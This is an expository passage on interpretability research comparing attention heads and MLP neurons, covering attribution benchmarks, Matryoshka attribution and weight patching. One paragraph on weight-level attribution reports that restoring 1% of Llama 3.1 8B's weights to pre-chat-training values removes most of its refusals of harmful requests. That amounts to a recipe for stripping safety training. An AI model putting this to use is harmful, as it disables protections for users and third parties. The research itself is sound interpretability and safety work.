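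The head's weights explain the result. In the residual stream, a country is slightly similar to its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 after subtracting the average country and city. But the head's query for a country has a similarity of −0.47 with its keys for that country's cities, and 0.01 with its keys for cities in other countries. The foreign city therefore gets the remaining attention because the country's own cities score low, not because it matches the query.

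In ordinary text, the pattern behind the label "foreign-city head" was much less clear, despite the head's 98% success rate and the explanation in the weights. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a", so the foreign-city head was connecting two different countries.

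Luger and colleagues checked this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so avoiding a match explains only part of why "Ivory" attended so strongly to "a". The researchers think they have found part of what the head does with places, and some of the texts that activate it most aren't about places.

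Depending on the head, a narrow task can mislead by showing only one of several jobs, one example of a broader job, or a clean version of something that is mixed with other effects in ordinary text. A high score on the task, or even a successful intervention, can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the task leaves out the texts on which they differ. Ordinary text alone isn't enough either. It would probably not have revealed the rule about cities, and the most activating examples for the answer-selection head would not have shown that it answers multiple-choice questions.

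### Smaller heads with a single output direction

If heads are the wrong unit, researchers could replace an attention layer with a learned set of simpler parts, as transcoders do for MLP blocks. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) does this with *low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, which trains thousands of small heads to reproduce the layer's output from its input, with only a few active at each position. Each small head writes along a single direction, as a neuron does, so its score can't combine several different outputs.

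The small heads' queries and keys, which determine where the heads read, could not be simplified as much. Giving them fewer dimensions than in the original heads made the reconstruction noticeably worse, so the researchers kept the original number and had groups of small heads share the same query and key weights.

Standard circuit tracing still uses the original model's attention, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026). The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention layers and the MLP blocks, and calls the result a *complete replacement model*. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, anyone can generate circuit graphs from this kind of model for Qwen3-1.7B on the Neuronpedia website. For each small head, the graph lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute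 most to its attention.

These lists explain the attention of the learned heads, which may differ from the original model's. Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, and its developers found that these are not simply copies of the original ones. Luger and colleagues also point out that a head that can copy any word needs many output directions. A method that allows only one direction per unit therefore has to split copying into many units, although copying may be better regarded as a single behaviour.

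### Are some units spread over several heads?

*Multitoken transcoders* keep the original attention patterns. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained them with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature becomes active at one token, moves to other tokens through its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns, and writes along one direction there. Together the features reconstruct either the attention layer's output or the residual stream after the whole layer. Many features had clear roles, including one that attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

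When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The features also became harder to interpret and more often linked apparently unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence that some units are spread over several heads. Flexibility could explain part of the difference, because a feature that may combine several attention patterns can always fit at least as well as one limited to a single pattern, but it less easily explains the loss of interpretability.

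There are also signs that units extend across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders needed to reach the same accuracy.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reached a similar conclusion by splitting up the weights instead of the activations. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any given text and keeps working when the others are removed, even in the combination chosen to do the most damage. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads, including those that attend to the previous token. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the method produces 38,912 pieces in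 total, and nobody has yet tested on a case with a known answer whether it separates real connections from accidental overlap between features.

Luger and colleagues are more cautious. They suspect that some units are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. Such an example would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when one looks at several together. So far, the evidence for spread-out units is mostly that they fit the model better.

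A multitoken transcoder takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain those patterns separately, by training matched pairs of query and key features to reproduce them. With one-dimensional features, they could not reproduce the patterns accurately while keeping the number of active features small. About a thousand features for various kinds of induction accounted for nearly all of the reproduction, however many other features they added.

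### Testing a suspected reason for attention

A more limited approach is to look for one chosen feature inside the original head. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in the ICML paper *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare cases in which the query and key match on that feature with cases in which they don't:

ΔC = (mean of q kᵀ when they match) − (mean of q kᵀ when they don't)

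Here q kᵀ is a table of the products of each query coordinate with each key coordinate. Suppose the query for "fruit" is (1, 1), the key for a fruit is (2, 1), and the key for any other item is (0, 1). Every row of the mean table is (2, 1) for fruit and (0, 1) for other items, so every row of the difference is (2, 0). The second key coordinate, which all items share, cancels out, and the first, which marks fruit, remains. In a real head, the researchers use singular value decomposition to find the few query and key directions that account for nearly all of ΔC.

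They first tested the method on small attention heads trained on an artificial retrieval task, where it recovered the known features as long as the head had enough dimensions for all of them. They then applied it to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the items in a list that belong to a given category. A single direction was enough for each of five categories, but the calculation yields a single direction almost automatically if the query hardly changes between prompts about, say, fruit. Better evidence comes from exchanging the keys' values in the combined five-dimensional space. This moved attention from an item in the requested category to one in another category. It didn't move all of the attention, but it moved much more than the same exchange in a random space of equal size.

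They also studied prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes, followed by a question such as which box contains the jam. A head can find the box by the object's identity or by its place in the order. In Llama's heads, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

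The same directions split each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. The method reconstructs part of the real head's scores and shows how much is missing, but it doesn't reconstruct the layer's output. It also requires the researcher to choose a feature in advance and build matching and non-matching examples, so it can test whether a head uses the order of the boxes, but it would not have revealed that the head in the Zambia passage was responding to a "Zambian" feature at the word "a".

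## Heads and neurons ranked by the same tests

Most of the studies so far used their own tasks, replacement values and measures of success, so it is hard to compare one study's results for heads with another's for neurons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare attribution methods on the same tests. Other researchers have since ranked heads and neurons together, on this benchmark and elsewhere. But a head is a much larger part of a model than a neuron, and this difference in size can determine the ranking.

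### The benchmark

One track of the benchmark measures how well a method finds the components behind a behaviour. It has four tasks: the name task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly, so the benchmark uses it only for the name task.

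Each prompt has a fixed partner, the *counterfactual*. For a colour question, the partner might list the same options in a different order, which changes the correct letter. To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues leave its components intact and replace the activations of all other components with those from the partner prompt. They then measure the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the partner's answer. As in the agreement tests, faithfulness f is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the whole model.

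A method has to rank all the components. The benchmark then measures the faithfulness of the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and combines the results into two scores:

area score = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

distance score = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the proportion of components in the circuit. A high area score means that the method finds components that help the model give the correct answer. A distance score near 0 means that the circuits behave like the whole model, including any parts that work against the correct answer.

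Since nobody knows the true circuits in these models, the benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit for the name task. The best method scored 0.81 on this model, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Replacing each connection exactly scored 0.28, possibly because it takes so much computation that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples.

Methods that rank connections between components generally do better on the benchmark than methods that rank the components themselves. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging gradients along a path gave an area score of 1.85 for connections and 0.76 for components on the name task in GPT-2 small. Part of the reason is that, when measuring size, the benchmark counts all of a kept component's outgoing connections, even if the task needs only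 one of them. It also counts a head and an MLP block in the same layer as nearly the same size, although the block has 24 times as many weights in GPT-2 small.

Arad and colleagues report on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and raised the result on this task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another discarded connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training prompts. Some of the tests are small. The colour task, for example, has only 50 questions in its private test set.

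The benchmark's other track compares ways of splitting a hidden vector into meaningful parts. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than "neurons", by which they mean single coordinates of any hidden vector. The result therefore provides little evidence about the hidden neurons of an MLP block.

### Two flaws in the area score

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues point out two problems with the area score. The first is that the logit gap has no upper limit, so faithfulness can rise far above 1 at some sizes and make up for poor results at others. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components, such as the negative name movers, work against the correct answer. A circuit that leaves one of them out replaces its activation with one from the partner prompt. That activation may lower the partner's answer instead, making the gap wider than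 in the whole model.

The second problem is that large circuits dominate the score. Seven of the ten sizes are 10% or smaller, but together they cover only a tenth of the area. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness stays near 0 until half the components are in the circuit and then rises to 1. This gives a triangle with an area of 0.5 × 1 / 2.

Arora and colleagues propose a second measure, *compactness*. For each circuit size, they calculate the share of test prompts on which the correct answer has a higher logit than the partner's answer. They average these shares over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as the step from 50% to 100%. Compactness can't exceed 1, and it is higher when small circuits give the right answer. It doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two logits, so a circuit that recovers most of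 the model's preference but falls just short of reversing the answer adds nothing to the score.

### Learning the ranking

Their own method learns one score for each component by training. The model's weights stay fixed, and all the scores start at zero. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a pair of prompts and a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into a mask, α_h = σ(s_h + c). The function σ gives a value between 0 and 1, and c is the constant that makes the masks add up to k.
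3. Run the model with each component's output set to α_h times its own value plus (1 − α_h) times its value on the partner prompt.
4. Use the gradient to change the scores so that the logit gap widens.

Suppose four components have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. With a budget of 2, c is 0 and the masks are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.7 and the masks are 0.58, 0.33, 0.06 and 0.02. A smaller budget lowers every mask but preserves their order. The circuits therefore nest like Russian dolls, which explains the name. Earlier methods that learn a mask usually need a separate penalty to keep the circuit small and a new training run for each size.

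The first training step gives nearly the same result as a gradient method. All the scores are zero, so every mask equals t = k/N, where N is the number of components. With ordinary gradient descent, the change in a component's score is proportional to

t(1 − t)(g_h − ḡ)

where g_h is the component's own value minus its partner value, multiplied by the gradient, and ḡ is the average of g_h over all components. Apart from its sign, g_h is the estimate that attribution patching uses, but calculated in a model that is already partly mixed with the partner run. Subtracting the same average from every component doesn't affect the ranking. Averaging over random budgets then gives a form of integrated gradients that puts the most weight on the middle of the path.

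Later steps differ because the gradients come from runs in which low-scoring components are mostly replaced. A component's score can then rise or fall depending on which others remain. Most of the improvement seems to come from this. On the benchmark's validation prompts, ranking heads and MLP blocks without any learning gave an average area score of 1.33, about the same as ordinary gradient methods. With learning, the score was 2.06, compared with 1.48 for the best earlier method that learns a mask.

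Matryoshka attribution took first place for connections on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average area score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score 1, so the higher score doesn't mean that its circuits are more faithful in the usual sense. An average faithfulness of 5.6 implies a score of at least 4.6 on the benchmark's other measure, distance, while a random ranking gets about 0.75. The winning circuits are therefore much worse than random ones on distance, because they were trained to widen the logit gap as far as possible. Training them to match the model's gap should reduce the distance.

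On the validation prompts, Matryoshka attribution had a higher area score for connections than integrated gradients (6.59 against 1.56) but lower compactness (0.83 against 0.93). Drawing small budgets more often during training raised its compactness above 0.9 and lowered its area score only slightly. The method is clearly the best at finding components that strengthen an answer, but it has no clear lead at finding the smallest circuit that gives the answer.

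### Heads, MLP blocks and neurons

Arora and colleagues also tested different kinds of unit in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows their results averaged over eight tasks, four on verb agreement and four on arithmetic with numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

| Units ranked | Area score, Matryoshka | Area score, integrated gradients | Compactness, Matryoshka | Compactness, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
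| Heads and MLP blocks | 1.45 | 1.14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| MLP neurons | 6.22 | 1.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| MLP neurons and heads | 6.25 | 1.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Random rankings had area scores of 0.20–0.25 and a compactness of about 0.03 or less, so all of these rankings are informative. The jump from 1.45 to 6.22 appears only with the learned scores and only in the measure that rewards exaggeration; compactness improves much less. Finer units give the training more ways to drop whatever opposes the answer, especially because it scores each neuron separately at every token but keeps or replaces a whole MLP block at all tokens together.

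The table can't show whether heads or neurons matter more. It has no row for heads alone, and in the row for neurons alone, the heads stay active without counting toward the budget. In the last row the heads do count, but the model has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. Heads are about 0.2% of the total, so a budget of 0.5% has room for all of them. Including them hardly changes the scores, as we would expect whether the tasks depend on five heads or five hundred.

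Arora and colleagues compared their ranking of heads and MLP blocks with those of other methods. The weaker gradient methods ranked MLP blocks clearly differently but ranked heads similarly, while the stronger methods gave similar rankings for both. A plausible reason is that an MLP block contains thousands of nonlinear units, so a gradient at one point poorly predicts the effect of replacing the whole block. This fits the earlier finding that RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. When a method needs little compute, its ranking of heads is probably safer to use than its ranking of MLP blocks.

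Some head rankings also carry over between tasks. The same two heads, in layers 15 and 16, rank highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months. An earlier study of arithmetic also found these heads.

### When heads and neurons share one pool

Yan and colleagues searched for sets of components that have the largest effect when replaced together. When they put heads and MLP neurons in one pool, their method chose almost only MLP neurons, even for very small sets. They say this is because MLP neurons are far more numerous (24,576 compared with 384 heads in GPT-2 medium) and because replacing them together has a much stronger effect.

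As in their single-neuron results, these "neurons" are coordinates of the MLP blocks' output. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and a residual stream of length 1,024, so it has 24,576 of these coordinates, compared with 98,304 hidden neurons.

Yan and colleagues also intervene differently on heads and MLP units. For a head, they replace only the attention weights, so the head reads from the positions it would have read on the other prompt, but the content at those positions still comes from the original prompt. For an MLP unit, they replace the output itself. A head that reads the same position on both prompts but copies a different word from it would therefore score zero, although replacing its output could change the answer.

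Their measure of effect has no upper limit, a weakness it shares with the area score. In one test of gender bias, they replaced activations on prompts like "The nurse said that" with those from "The man said that" and measured the change in the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she". Replacing up to 5% of the MLP units in GPT-2 medium multiplied this ratio by 68 million on average. In a different bias test, replacing 40% of the heads raised a similar ratio by only 40%. The prompts differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the size of the first suggests that the MLP interventions pushed the model far outside its normal range.

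To get mixed sets, Yan and colleagues treated each MLP block as one component. They used prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =" and replaced activations with those from a prompt with another number or operation. Of the ten components the method now chose in LLaMA-13B, eight were heads and two were MLP blocks. Of the 15 it chose in LLaMA-7B, 14 were heads and one was a block. Although most of the chosen components were heads, blocks made up only 2.4% of the pool in LLaMA-13B and 20% of the selected set, so the method chose them about eight times as often as chance would.

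The choice of unit can therefore make either kind of component look dominant. One way to correct for this is to count weights. In GPT-2 medium, a head has four matrices of 1,024 × 64 numbers, or 262,144 weights, leaving out the small bias terms. A hidden neuron has an input direction and an output direction of 1,024 numbers each, or 2,048 weights. One head is as large as 128 hidden neurons, so a search that penalizes each head and each neuron equally puts neurons at a disadvantage unless they are very numerous or very effective. Output coordinates have no clear weight count, because they share the input weights of all the hidden neurons in the layer.

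### Where training changed the weights

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Weight Patching*, 2026) also score heads and individual neurons with one formula, but they replace weights instead of activations. They argue that a component can matter during a run only because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier ones. To find where a model learned to follow instructions, they copy one component's weights from a version that has had further training into the base model. They then give the base model the same prompt and check whether its internal state moves closer to one associated with following the instruction.

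That state is a concept vector, the average difference between the trained model's residual streams with and without an instruction at a chosen layer, the *anchor*. If F is the similarity between a model's stream at the anchor and this direction, a component's score is

score = [F(base with swapped weights) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

For example, if F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the trained model and 0.3 after the swap, the component has restored a fifth of the difference.

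Sun and colleagues describe a sequence in which components in shallow layers supply features of the instruction, heads in the middle layers gather and route them, and later components turn the result into a response. Heads played a similar role in the name task and in factual recall, where they moved information that other components had prepared. Sun and colleagues also used the scores to decide how to merge several specialized models, and this method had the best average performance of those they compared.

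However, part of this sequence follows from how they set up the analysis. They treat components before the anchor as possible suppliers and those after it as part of carrying out the instruction. They also score the later components mainly by how much they change the next-token probabilities, so the early and late scores aren't on the same scale.

The tests for heads and neurons aren't quite equal either. Sun and colleagues can swap the weights of every head, but for neurons they mostly rely on a gradient estimate and check only the top candidates exactly. They swap all three of a neuron's weight vectors but only a head's query and output matrices, because several heads may share the key and value matrices. The head test therefore misses changes in what the head picks up from the words it reads. Even so, with the common head size of 128, a head swap involves about 85 times as many weights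 as a neuron swap.

Arora and colleagues avoid the size problem when they apply Matryoshka attribution to weights. They divide the weights, including the attention matrices, into vectors as long as the residual stream, such as one neuron's output direction. They looked for the part of chat training that makes Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. Restoring the top 1% of the weights to their values before chat training raised the model's score on a test of compliance with such requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. Restoring the same share of weights chosen by a gradient method raised the compliance score only to 59.5 and did more damage to the model's ability to follow detailed instructions.

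### Removing heads at random

Researchers can also measure how well the model does a task instead of using internal directions or logit gaps. Removing one head at a time is slow, though, because each removal requires running the whole test again. A model with 1,024 heads needs 1,024 evaluations to find one head, and about five times as many to build a set of five by repeating the search after each choice. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes many random heads at once and works out the effect of each from the combined results.

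In an invented example, an intact model scores 80 on a test. It scores 50 without heads A and C, 70 without B and C, and 40 without A and B. If the effects of removing each head add up, we can calculate each head's contribution without removing any head on its own. The losses are A + C = 30, B + C = 10 and A + B = 40, so A contributes 30 points, B contributes 10 and C contributes none.

Using three tests for three heads saves no tests, but the method can save many when only a few of many heads matter. Bair and colleagues use Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and choose the heads with the most negative coefficients. In theory, the number of evaluations needed grows with K log(N/K), where N is the number of heads and K is the number that matter. In practice, the method needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations than searching one head at a time, with comparable results.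 It also worked better when each head was absent from about the same number of tests than when the absences were purely random.

They applied the method to Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and looked for heads involved in maths, programming, swearing and rhyming. Setting as few as five heads to zero lowered scores on the target task by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. Heads found with 100 school maths problems also mattered for a separate arithmetic test. Other heads were important for many tasks, which is a reason to test any supposed "maths head" on tasks other than maths.

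Assuming that effects add up is risky because of self-repair, as with the backup name movers. Random removal can help, since some tests will remove a name mover and its backups together. But the regression treats such interactions as noise and gives each head a single number, so it can't show that one head matters only when another is missing.

Bair and colleagues say that these abilities depend on small sets of heads "rather than individual neurons". They searched only among heads, so their experiments don't support the claim about neurons. They also report that the selected heads are not sufficient, since a model performs poorly when it keeps them but loses most of its other heads. Five heads are not a very small part of the network by the standards of neuron studies. In Llama 3.1 8B, their query and output weights equal in number all the weights of about 430 hidden neurons.

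### Making the comparison fair

A fair test could start by comparing heads and neurons with the same total number of weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, ten heads have about as many weights as 850 hidden neurons, leaving out the key and value weights that heads share. Researchers could also reasonably match the number of independent directions the components can write in. A head in this model can write in 128 directions and a neuron in only one, so ten heads would be compared with 1,280 neurons. If the same kind of component did better in both comparisons, the result would be much more convincing. The researchers should also either score both kinds at individual tokens or alter both at all tokens.

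The replacement values have to match too. On the name task, Arad and colleagues report attribution patching scores with average activations and with activations from the partner prompt. In GPT-2 small, the area scores were 0.29 with averages and 1.20 with partner values. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the order was reversed, with 0.71 for averages and 0.26 for partner values. Because the replacement value can change a single method's score this much, a study that sets heads to zero but patches neurons can't show which matter more. For heads, the replacement should cover the whole output, not just the attention weights.

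Each selected set also needs its own random control sets, with the same number of units from the same layers. Heads and neurons need separate controls because removing 850 random neurons may do much more or much less damage than removing ten random heads. Each needs many control sets because their effects can vary widely, as they did for visual heads. The comparison should measure how much the selected set's effect exceeds those of its controls, since a large effect alone might only mean that the model is sensitive to any change of that size.

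Finally, some tasks should mainly require copying from the prompt and others should mainly require stored knowledge. The comparison would favour heads if it used only the name task, and neurons if it used only verb agreement.
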